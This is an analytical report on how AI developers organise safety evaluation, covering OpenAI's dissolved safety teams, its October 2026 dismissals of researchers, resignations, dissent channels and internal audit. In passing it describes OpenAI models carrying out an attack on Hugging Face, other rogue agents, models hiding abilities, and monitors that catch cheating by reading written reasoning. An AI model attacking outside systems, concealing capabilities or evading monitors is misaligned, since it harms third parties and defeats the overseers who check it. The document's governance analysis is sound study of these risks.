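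Another former employee wrote that safety procedures had been "very siloed" and that it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it. This suggests that any handover would have started from poor records. The complaint covers the person's whole time at the company, so it doesn't show that the new structure caused the confusion.

OpenAI dropped at least one safety commitment around the same time. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety there, noticed that the company's April 2025 framework no longer promised to test models after further training on dangerous tasks. He accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because its list of changes left this one out. Anyone who took over the work and relied on that list wouldn't have known about the change.

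### The disputed break-up of July 2026

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to that report, senior staff in existing teams had taken over separate areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI described the change as streamlining. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Altman had told employees to cut back on "side quests".

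"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said, adding that the research leaders for each area all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Engadget corrected its original story and apologised in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), saying it understood that Scandinaro's departure as head was the only change to the team. TNW added the denial to its article but noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

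The two sides agree on more than the headlines suggest. OpenAI confirmed in its statement that responsibility is divided by risk area, and TNW treats that division as undisputed. Scandinaro no longer leads the team but still works at OpenAI, on the implications of AI that improves itself. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The two sides still disagree about whether the people doing this work form a team, which depends partly on how "team" is defined.

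The dispute may also be about dates. OpenAI had said in April 2025 that several teams shared the preparedness work, so much of what the Financial Times described could have happened more than a year earlier. If so, the July 2026 change removed a head who had served about five months and left the structure underneath roughly as it was. Scandinaro may instead have begun to bring the work back together, and OpenAI then reversed this. Neither public account has enough detail to show which happened.

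Brockman said that advances in the technology required "more robust" safeguards and that the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. He and Altman had made a similar argument when Superalignment closed, so he didn't invent it to explain the summer's problems. TNW gives a version that is easier to test, which is that a central team can become a place where people file warnings without acting on them.

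In a September interview with Stratechery, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman described what integration had meant after the Hugging Face attack. He said that OpenAI had assigned 25% of its production engineers to securing its own systems, and that teams now had to work together "very tightly in a loop" with much higher standards. A safety team could hardly have reassigned those engineers alone, since it doesn't control them. But these changes followed a serious incident and had Brockman's support, so they show more about what OpenAI can do in an emergency than about what happens when a biology specialist has a doubt in an ordinary week.

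Brockman's argument is in some tension with the company's denial. If the risk leaders all report to Jain, they are still in a safety organisation, divided by subject. If they sit in the teams that build models, they are closer to the work but under more pressure from the launch schedule. TNW assumed that they were in the teams shipping the product, which OpenAI's statement doesn't confirm. An employee can sit with one team and report to another, as in a hub-and-spoke arrangement, but OpenAI hasn't described its structure that way.

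Going through the six items for each OpenAI team shows how uneven the public record is.

| What had to pass on | Superalignment | AGI Readiness | Mission Alignment | Preparedness (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Schulman, for about three months | Chief economist for one part, various teams for the rest | Various teams | A leader for each risk area |
| Test suites | No release tests | No release tests | No release tests | Evaluations in all three areas continued for Astra |
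| Thresholds | None known | None known | None known | The 2025 framework stayed in force |
| Computing power | Part of the research budget | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Open findings | Not public | Some projects moved to Mission Alignment | Not public | Not public |
| Overall view | Schulman, for alignment research | No known successor to Brundage | Achiam, until he left | Jain and the Safety Advisory Group |

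Preparedness does best in this comparison, mainly because OpenAI had written down its thresholds and published its test results. Its weak point is probably keeping an overall view of the risks, because Jain is responsible for all of safety systems, whereas a head of Preparedness could concentrate on catastrophic risks. Also in July 2026, Heidecke and Agarwal left and OpenAI put safety under research. Three people who had each overseen several risks changed jobs or left within weeks of one another, while the company was still working out what its models had done to Hugging Face.

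### Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in 2023 but kept its Office of Responsible AI. The team had helped product designers apply the office's rules. Platformer reported in March 2023 that the team had about 30 people at its largest, in 2020. Microsoft moved most of them to other teams in October 2022, leaving about seven, and then cut the rest during a round of 10,000 layoffs.

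In a 2022 recording that Platformer obtained, Microsoft vice president John Montgomery told the staff that more of this work would move into the product teams. He also said that senior executives wanted to get OpenAI's latest models to customers very quickly. Microsoft thus cited both good organisation and speed, as OpenAI did in 2026. The central office was still responsible for the rules, but former members told Platformer that the company had lost the people who turned those rules into product designs.

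In one memo, the team warned that an image generator could harm artists' livelihoods and suggested ways to reduce the damage. Employees said that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without adopting the suggestions, while Microsoft said it had changed the tool to address the concerns. The launch came before the final cuts, so the team had failed to prevail even while it still existed.

Microsoft then counted nearly 350 people working on responsible AI in May 2023, just over a third of them full-time, and more than 400 by the following spring, over half of them full-time. These figures suggest that the closure didn't reduce Microsoft's total effort for long, though Microsoft decides whom to include. In March 2024 a Microsoft engineer publicly complained that the company's image tool, by then called Copilot Designer, still produced violent and sexual pictures. This was a different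 harm from the one in the memo, and it isn't clear that the old team would have prevented it.

Meta dispersed its Responsible AI team in November 2023, according to The Information. Most of the staff moved to the group building generative AI products, and others moved to AI infrastructure. Meta said the staff would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. Business Insider had already reported that the team had little autonomy, that it had to negotiate at length to put its ideas into practice, and that earlier cuts had left little of it. Closing a team so weak probably loses less than closing a strong one.

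Meta published a framework for catastrophic risks in February 2025. That August, Reuters revealed internal guidelines that had allowed Meta's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages. Legal, policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved the guidelines. A separate safety team might have objected, but several of the people who gave approval were already responsible for raising objections.

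Meta again had a named team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment by the time of the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey. The new team doesn't directly replace the old one, which worked largely on issues such as bias. Meta's case suggests that a company can disperse its specialists and find three years later that it needs a group of them again, with different skills.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a much smaller safety team. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that the team had consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. CNN had reported in January that three people who led work on safety and model behaviour had announced their departures in the preceding weeks. Around the time of these reports, xAI's chatbot, Grok, was producing large numbers of sexualised images of real people, including children.

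A former employee told The Verge in February that safety was "a dead org" at xAI. Musk publicly responded to such criticism by saying that safety is everyone's job. This is fully distributed evaluation, and it fails the first item on the list because no one in particular is responsible for each risk. xAI did have written thresholds, in a framework from August 2025, but thresholds need people to run the tests, and months later the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. SpaceX had acquired xAI by then, and xAI's staffing may have changed since.

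In a team of two or three, ordinary resignations can do as much damage as a formal closure. If each person independently has a 20% chance of leaving in a year (an invented figure), a three-person team has less than a 1% chance of losing everyone, but about a 50% chance of losing at least one person, who may be the only one who knows how a test works.

### Whether closing a team means less safety work

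The cases above give some support to the common view that dissolving a safety team is a sign that a company has stopped caring about safety, but less than the view's popularity suggests. Lawfare took this view after OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, writing that the best explanation, "it would seem", was that the company no longer took catastrophic risk seriously.

The staffing evidence is strongest for AGI safety, the field Superalignment worked in. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reports an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, that about 30 people there had worked on AGI safety and only about 16 remained by August. Kokotajlo was a critic of the company and didn't say how many new people had joined, but a separate count is consistent with his estimate. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the team's main paper, had twelve authors, and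 at least seven had left by the end of that August. Two of the seven lost their jobs in April, before the closure, over alleged leaks.

OpenAI also grew, from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 a year later, by Obsolete's figures. The drop from 30 people to 16 was therefore a drop from nearly 4% of the company to less than 1%. Even if nobody had left, the share would have fallen to 1.8%, so growth and departures each roughly halved it. The closure may have caused some of the departures, but Goldman also reports that some of those who stayed were able to continue similar work in other teams.

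Zico Kolter's more recent figure of about 200 safety staff covers everyone who works on safety, whereas Kokotajlo counted only those concerned with AGI, so it can't show a recovery. A company could report steady or rising safety numbers while moving people from long-term research to blocking jailbreaks.

Some of the teams' work clearly survived. Bowen Baker and Leo Gao, two of the authors who stayed, and Mądry, the former head of Preparedness, helped write OpenAI's March 2025 study of how to catch a model cheating by reading its written reasoning. OpenAI's current monitors work on the same principle, so this may be the most useful research to come from former members of the closed or reorganised teams. But nobody had made sure that the company used the research everywhere it was needed, and the monitors weren't running on the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack.

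OpenAI has also kept publishing about safety since the summer of 2026. Its *Safety* page lists a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, announced on November 9, and *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, describes the company's protections from research to release. In August, in remarks quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter, Altman said the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring. He gave no figure, but the shift he described is the opposite of what Superalignment's members described in 2024.

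A count of publications is a poor measure of how carefully people worked on them. David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and wrote that AI companies weren't "nearly careful enough". The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarises his complaint as being about a culture that leaves too little room for care between launches. Twelve reports would look like steady output to an outsider, but Robinson thought the pace was part of the problem. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

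Later incidents are an even weaker guide. Models became far more capable between 2023 and 2026, which creates new ways for things to go wrong however a developer organises its safety work. There are few serious cases, and several have obvious causes besides a reorganisation. The Hugging Face attack came before the reported break-up of Preparedness. At xAI, resignations and the image scandal came so close together that it is impossible to separate the effects of the loss of staff, the leadership's attitude and the product's design.

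A closure and a decline in safety work can have the same cause. If executives lose interest in safety research, they may refuse the researchers computing power, the researchers may leave, and the company may then close what remains of the team. The closure itself then adds little to the damage. Superalignment fits this pattern fairly well, because its shortage of chips came months before it was closed. In February 2024 the team still had its name, its public pledge and a listed co-leader who no longer took part in its work.

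## Handling disagreement inside the company

Jan Leike disagreed with OpenAI's leaders for a long time, but the public heard about it only when he resigned. Most disagreements at an AI developer are much smaller. For example, an evaluator may think a score is a real warning while a manager thinks the test is broken. Handling these disputes well is part of evaluating models well, because an unwelcome finding has to reach someone who can act on it.

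### Where a finding gets stuck

The usual failure with a central team is that it records a finding and nobody acts on it. The executive reads the recommendation on the first page of the team's report, and the launch goes ahead. An evaluator's doubts may be in the report, but nobody has to answer them. After this happens a few times, evaluators probably put less effort into writing up doubtful findings.

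In distributed evaluation, the local manager tends to settle disagreements in conversation. Suppose an evaluator on the model team suspects that the model is hiding an ability. The manager replies that the grader has been unreliable all month, and they agree to look again after the launch. The manager may well be right, and often knows the grader better than anyone else. But no one outside the team hears the concern, and there is no record of it. An auditor a year later can count the central team's warnings that executives rejected, but has no way to count concerns that local managers settled in conversation.

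Some companies rely on one respected person to settle disputes. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until September 2024, often had to judge arguments between safety-minded researchers and more commercially minded staff, according to Fortune (2024). This arrangement can work well, but it ends when that person leaves.

A second route for reporting findings helps embedded evaluators most. In the earlier worked example, they passed on only 60% of what they found, and decision-makers heard about 51% of dangerous capabilities, against 57% with a central team. Suppose embedded evaluators use another route to pass on a quarter of the findings that would otherwise stop with their manager. They then pass on 70%, and decision-makers hear about nearly 60% of dangerous capabilities, which puts the embedded evaluators ahead. This slightly overstates the benefit, because some findings stop when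 the evaluator doesn't see that they are important, and another reporting route can't fix that.

### Ways to report a disagreement

The simplest channel is a written dissent that stays attached to the recommendation. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee who disagrees with a document can formally refuse to concur and write down why, and the managers responsible have to respond in writing. If the employee still disagrees after the decision, a panel of people who weren't involved can review the question under a separate procedure. At an AI developer, a dissent like this would be most useful where a committee gives a single recommendation. The chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has the final say within the group, so the chief executive could receive a confident recommendation from a committee that was evenly divided. A one-page minority view would show the split, and it would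 take little of the company's time unless some people started to dissent from everything.

Direct access to the board is better suited to disputes about executives, such as a chief executive who keeps overruling the evaluators without giving reasons. Directors are part-time and can't settle every argument about a grader. Going to the board is difficult for staff because it looks like an accusation. If directors meet evaluators on a regular schedule, without executives in the room, an evaluator can raise a problem without asking for a meeting that everyone will notice.

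Anonymous reporting works best when someone may have broken a rule. In the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff a way to report possible breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. It also promised to protect them from retaliation and to let reports about the officer's own conduct go to a director. This provision matters because the officer at the time, Jared Kaplan, was also the company's chief science officer. OpenAI lets staff report suspected breaches of its framework under a general policy on raising concerns, which it published in 2024. California law also protects some reports about serious dangers.

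These channels offer little anonymity when only three people have seen the test result being reported. A channel for breaches also covers only what the policy forbids. An evaluator who thinks the company has misjudged a borderline score has no breach to report, because the policy asks the company to make that judgement. The channel covers even less when a developer turns firm commitments into recommendations, as Anthropic did with some of its own in February 2026.

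Pilots in the United States can report their own errors to a system run by NASA, which removes their names from the reports. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator usually imposes no penalty. The regulator gives up some punishments in exchange for learning about near misses it would otherwise never hear of.

Developers also need rules for talking to outside researchers, because evaluators constantly explain a model's quirks to outside testers, compare methods with other companies and ask specialists whether a result is plausible. A workable rule would name the outside contacts, list what staff may tell them without asking, and specify who approves anything else and how quickly. If a reviewer takes two weeks, staff will either go around the reviewer or stop asking outsiders anything. The rule must also specify what happens to someone who makes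 a mistake in good faith. According to three former employees, OpenAI was unclear on these points, and that lack of clarity is central to the best-known dispute so far.

### The October 2026 dismissals

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an unnamed outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying they had violated "our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". OpenAI said its investigation had found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", but didn't say what the information was or who had received it. The Journal later named the researchers as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

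Korbak, Balesni and Wang all worked close to the issues on which OpenAI most needed outsiders to trust it. Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, and both helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the attack. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases and coined the term "pacing", which became the name of a campaign to slow frontier AI development.

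A week later they published a letter to three oversight bodies: the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council. In it, Korbak and colleagues gave a separate account for each person:

- Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's policies as they stood at the time. The company was still writing its rules for the investigation while he was working on it, and the investigation couldn't succeed without close contact with outsiders.
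- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He had kept his managers informed, discussed the work with directors and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. When she no longer needed it she asked the IT department to remove her access, which it failed to do. She later opened a sensitive message by accident, because the two inboxes were mixed together, and told the executive within minutes.

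They also denied leaking a story to The Information about new AI designs that would be harder to monitor. They wrote that the story had damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits for such designs. They mentioned rumours about a board-level memo and said that OpenAI had never asked them about it.

OpenAI replied the next morning. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its statement that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, also quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but had given him no further details. Balesni, also on X, wrote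 that he believed all three had been "fired for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

| Point in dispute | OpenAI | The three researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the rules were clear | They broke "clear policies" | The rules for the Hugging Face investigation were still changing |
| Whether they mishandled information | They went outside company procedures | Dealing with outsiders was part of the job, and Wang's access was an IT failure |
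| Why OpenAI fired them | A breach of trust | Balesni: they put safety ahead of the company's interests |

Much of both accounts could be true. Someone can act in good faith, with a manager's support, and still break a written rule by sending a document. A company can also enforce a real rule more strictly against people whose work has become inconvenient. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing what the rules said in August and whether OpenAI had enforced them before, and neither is public.

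The researchers' account is one-sided, but it is specific. OpenAI could quickly check Wang's request to the IT department or Balesni's messages to his managers, and the three sent their claims to people with the authority to order such a check, so inventing these details would have been reckless. OpenAI's account is much harder to test because it is so general. The company may have good reasons for that, including the privacy of former employees and the secrecy of the information. Joshua Achiam, who was OpenAI's chief futurist until he left in July, wrote that safety researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets. But he thought that the kind of information the three had supposedly mishandled mattered a great deal, and that the company had said too little about it.

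Wang's case is the hardest to reconcile with the original report of a leak to a safety organisation, because her version involves no outsider. If her account is complete, OpenAI dismissed someone who had reported her own mistake within minutes of making it. Pilots who do the same are normally safe from punishment, because punishing them would discourage others from reporting mistakes. Similarly, the next employee who opens the wrong email may now decide to keep quiet about it.

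Details of a new OpenAI design are valuable to competitors, and Balesni's project involved talking to those competitors. Security staff would be right to worry about that even if he did everything he says he did. This makes it more important for a developer to write down in advance what such a person may share, as the three asked OpenAI to do. They also asked it to preserve its ability to monitor frontier models, and to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, because they feared the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. In mid-November, however, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other outside assessors.

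The Safety and Security Committee could resolve part of the dispute without revealing secrets. It could have someone outside management read the files and publish one sentence about each person, saying whether they had broken a rule that was written down at the time.

OpenAI had been through a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning, over alleged leaks (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Aschenbrenner later said in a podcast interview that he had sent three outside researchers a document about safety and security for comment, after removing what he thought was sensitive. He also said that he had earlier given some directors a memo criticising the company's security, and that OpenAI had told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI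 told the New York Times that his concerns had not led to his departure.

In each of the two episodes, thirty months apart, a researcher who was in touch with directors shared an edited document with outsiders and thought this was normal, while the company considered it a leak. The similarity suggests that OpenAI's rules about outside contacts were still unclear to some of the people who needed them most, long after the company had reason to fix them, though it doesn't show who was right in either case.

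### David Robinson's essay

On October 3, two days after the news of the dismissals, The Atlantic published David Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". TechCrunch covered both stories and reported no connection between them. Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years. He led transparency work on the safety team, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). He also helped draft the company's preparedness framework and oversaw the safety reports for its launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026). He therefore knew both OpenAI's rules and the evidence it published to show it had followed them.

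Robinson's main argument was about iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for learning by releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards. He wrote that "this approach, by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are getting bigger as the systems become more capable. His examples were the Hugging Face attack and the other cases of rogue agents that OpenAI kept discovering afterwards. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

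Robinson also wrote that in all his time at OpenAI, he never met a colleague with experience of making aircraft fly safely, preventing reactor meltdowns or keeping a financial system stable. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote.

The comparison with other industries needs care, because they learned from failures too. Investigators have made flying safer largely by studying crashes, and American nuclear plants changed how they trained operators after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. But a plane crash has a limited number of victims, and investigators can usually ground the remaining planes. Robinson's argument depends on whether AI failures will also stay limited. The Hugging Face attack was limited. If a future failure isn't, the company won't get to improve its safeguards afterwards, so it can't rely on learning from failures.

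Engineers at a nuclear plant can also estimate how often a pump breaks and work out how many spares they need, but AI developers can't make similar estimates for their models. Robinson himself described the available tests of whether a model shares human values as "coarse". People hired from nuclear power would bring habits such as independent checks and reporting near misses, but they couldn't calculate how likely a model is to misbehave any better than OpenAI's present staff can.

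Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) has the fullest version of OpenAI's reply. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. He listed improvements to security, training, outside evaluation and monitoring. Constantin notes that in the same week OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests. This supports Pusateri's claim about holding back models and is evidence against the view that OpenAI never lets safety delay a product. It is still consistent with Robinson's narrower complaint, since a company can work too hastily and then stop a bad model at the last moment. Pusateri's statement, as reported, doesn't address the lack of people from other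 high-risk industries.

In his account of why he left, Robinson wondered whether he should have stayed and fought for changes in staffing and culture, but wrote that he and his colleagues "were so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time even to consider big changes. He doesn't seem to have been afraid to speak. A company can have every channel described above and still receive few dissents if the people who would write them are always preparing the next launch. Robinson concluded that pressure for safety has to come partly from outside the company.

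### Leaving and speaking out

On May 17, 2024, Leike wrote publicly that over the previous years OpenAI's safety culture and processes had "taken a back seat to shiny products". On the same day, Vox reported that the company had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it. They weren't allowed to reveal that the agreement existed, and anyone who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned.

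For many employees, that equity was most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left that April, refused to sign and expected to give up shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the clause and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that contained similar provisions. OpenAI dropped the clause within days and released most former employees from their promises.

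In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements that block criticism over safety risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and to protect people who go public after other channels have failed. Anthropic has since promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

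Besides restricting people who leave through exit agreements, a company can discourage disagreement among current employees. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on research into the dangers of AGI, and told Fortune (2024) that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish. An evaluator who can't publish a worrying result, and whose manager isn't interested in it, has few options besides resigning.

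Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes public dissent as a late stage in a familiar cycle. A company sets up an idealistic team, executives gradually lose interest and cut its funding, and some of its members speak out. The company then dissolves the team in a reorganisation and says the team's work is everyone's responsibility. Platformer cites Frances Haugen at Meta and Timnit Gebru at Google as earlier examples. If this is right, a resignation letter is a poor early warning, because the decisions that led to it may be a year old.

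Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned on February 9, 2026. In a public letter he wrote that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, including AI. He said he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" in himself, at the company and in society. He also said he was proud of his recent work on internal transparency at Anthropic. The letter is very weak evidence about how Anthropic evaluates its models, because it gave no example of a test the company had skipped or a warning it had ignored, though many readers took it as a warning about the company.

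The same month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive in early January. She had opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. KFGO reported that OpenAI accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". Outsiders can't tell from these reports whether her opposition contributed to her dismissal.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 had far more political effect than any of these. His letter drew more than 100 million views within days and helped to bring three senators with very different views on AI behind the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Coxon had spent three years on pre-training research at OpenAI and Anthropic, so he had helped to build models rather than test them for danger. He claimed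 that people building AI across the industry "earnestly believe it could kill us all". *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that a senior colleague publicly agreed with him, which suggests that people at Anthropic can say this without resigning first.

### What a resignation can prove

People who are content with their employer rarely publish essays about it, so public resignations come from an unrepresentative group. Suppose two hypothetical companies each have 200 safety staff, and 20 at company A and 80 at company B are seriously worried about how their company works. If each worried person has a 5% chance of quitting publicly in a given year, and nobody else does so, company A will average one public resignation a year and company B will average four. If exit agreements at company B cut that chance to 1%, its average falls to 0.8, which is lower than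 company A's even though company B has four times as many worried staff.

| Company | Worried staff | At least one public resignation in a year | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 200 | 64% | 2% |
| B | 80 of 200 | 98% | 57% |
| B, with strict exit agreements | 80 of 200 | 55% | 1% |

A single resignation is weak evidence because it is likely at both companies. Four in a year would be much stronger evidence, but only if people decide independently, and they often don't. Several may leave after the same incident or because a friend left. In the bottom row, which is the most troubling, the company with four times as many worried people is less likely than company A to have a public resignation. Before May 2024, silence from former OpenAI employees was very weak evidence that they had no concerns.

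Motives are also hard to judge from outside. Some readers of Robinson's essay said that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how much stock they own or have sold. The request is reasonable, but the disclosure could either strengthen or weaken the critic's credibility. Someone who still holds shares loses money if the criticism hurts the company, which makes the criticism more believable. Someone who has already sold can speak without that risk, so objecting on grounds of conscience may take less conviction. Former colleagues can't reliably judge each other's motives either. Kokotajlo knew many of the people who left OpenAI in 2024 but could only suspect that they shared his reasons.

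Resignations are most useful when they include claims that other people can check. Leike's complaint about computing power could be checked, and six people later gave Fortune a similar account. Robinson's claim about the missing safety engineers can also be checked, because OpenAI could refute it by naming a few. Readers have no way to test a general statement that a company has lost its way, though it may be sincere and even correct.

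Employees who stay can also provide evidence. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition. Far more people signed it than have left in protest, and the signers still had jobs to lose. But the petition was about the pace of AI development, which Altman has also agreed should slow down, so a signature isn't evidence of what someone thinks of OpenAI's evaluations.

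An anonymous survey of everyone who works on safety would be better than either, if an outside body ran it and asked the same questions each year. That body could ask people whether they had kept a concern to themselves in the past year, and whether anyone had answered the last one they raised. The inspector general of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has surveyed that agency's staff about its safety culture since 1998. An AI developer could do the same for very little money and would hear from contented staff as well as unhappy ones.

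## Adding internal audit and outside assessors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general can ask its staff awkward questions partly because the inspector general's office has no reactor licensing decisions of its own to defend. AI developers can add people in a similar position. Internal auditors, the third line in the three lines model, check the company's controls for the board. A resident assessor is employed by an outside body but works inside the developer, with nearly the same access as staff.

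### What another check can repair

Auditors and assessors help with different problems. In the earlier example, out of every 100 dangerous capabilities, a central team found 60 and passed on 57, while embedded evaluators found 85 and passed on 51. Suppose an auditor recovers half of the findings that staff didn't pass on, and a resident assessor runs separate tests, finds 30% of what staff missed, and reports all of it to the decision-makers. These two figures are invented, like the earlier ones.

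| Out of 100 dangerous capabilities | Central team | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the decision-makers | 57 | 51 |
| Found but not passed on | 3 | 34 |
| Never found | 40 | 15 |
| Reach them once an auditor is added | 58.5 | 68 |
| Reach them once an assessor is added instead | 69 | 55.5 |

The auditor helps the embedded evaluators a lot but adds little for the central team, which loses only three findings as they are reported upward. The assessor mainly helps the central team. On these numbers, a company should start with internal audit if its evaluation is distributed and with outside assessors if it has a central team.

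The table overstates what an auditor adds, though, because an auditor can only recover findings that left a record. If a third of the embedded evaluators' lost findings exist in writing, and the auditor catches half of those, the total rises from 51 to about 57, which only matches the central team without an auditor. A company that distributes its evaluations therefore has to get people to write down doubtful results before an audit can help much. An audit that ends a month after a launch also comes too late for that launch.

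Neither internal auditors nor outside assessors can make up for missing science. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks much of the talk about auditing AI companies puts "the cart before the horse". Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute. An auditor can confirm that a developer ran its test for scheming on the right model at the right time, but not whether the test would catch a model that schemes, which is a research question.

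### Setting up internal audit

A company that wants an internal audit unit has to decide what the unit will examine, who will staff it, how often it will report, what it may access and how it will reach the board. Gomez and colleagues work through the first four of these decisions for frontier developers.

The head of the internal audit unit, usually called the chief audit executive, draws up an audit plan based on the company's largest risks, and the board approves it. Audits of models need scarce specialists, while audits of the technical systems around them, such as logging, access controls and incident response, mostly need skills that IT auditors already have. Audits of governance, including release gates and executives' power to override them, cost the least, and their results stay valid longest.

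The Hugging Face incident is a good argument for starting with the systems. An auditor who knew nothing about machine learning could have found the gap in OpenAI's monitoring by comparing a list of everything the company was running with a list of what it was monitoring. But someone would have had to put monitoring on the audit plan before July 2026, which is easier to recommend in hindsight.

**Staff.** The unit can consist of employees, an outside firm, or a mixture. Gomez and colleagues favour the mixture, with a permanent chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. The chief knows the company and can decide how much each outsider needs to see, so a virologist who checks the biology tests doesn't have to learn how the company trains its models. The outsiders bring skills that a small permanent team couldn't maintain, and they make the results more believable to others. The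 design is sensible but depends heavily on the chief, who chooses the specialists and sets the questions.

Gomez and colleagues list annual, half-yearly and quarterly audits, one-off reviews, and continuous auditing, in which software constantly checks the controls. They cite an estimate that major models appeared roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would cover about three releases. At the ten-week interval between Anthropic's two autumn models, it would cover about five. They recommend different frequencies for different subjects. For instance, a company could audit its governance every year, its monitoring every quarter, and its model evaluations after an incident or a surprising score.

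An auditor might want information ranging from policies and organisation charts, through internal reports and staff interviews, to evaluation logs and source code. Interviews and incident records probably offer the best balance of usefulness and security risk, because they show how people really behave and are less useful to a thief than code. For the most sensitive material, Gomez and colleagues suggest tiered access, time limits, or a clean room, which is an isolated environment for inspecting it.

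Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that internal auditors who report directly to the board would give directors a more accurate picture of the company's risks and of how well it manages them. He also suggests that the audit team could be a contact point for whistleblowers. This would help an evaluator whose manager has dismissed a borderline result, because taking a doubt to an auditor is a less drastic step than taking it to a director.

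In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside checks at frontier developers went beyond particular technical claims and security certificates to cover corporate governance. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to report assessments of their risk processes to the board or an equivalent body, but it doesn't require them to set up an audit unit to carry out those assessments.

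### Limits of internal audit

The first of three limits Schuett names is friction. Auditors need time from the people they audit, and on a safety team those people are usually preparing the next launch, so a week of interviews is a week they can't spend testing. Audits of governance and systems cause less friction because they mostly don't interfere with releases.

Senior management can also capture the audit unit. Auditors report to the board, but they work in the same building as the executives and may hope for a better job in the company later. Gomez and colleagues, summarising Schuett, mention that it is difficult to stay independent in fast-moving companies still led by their founders. A founder who can influence board appointments can also influence the people to whom the auditors report.

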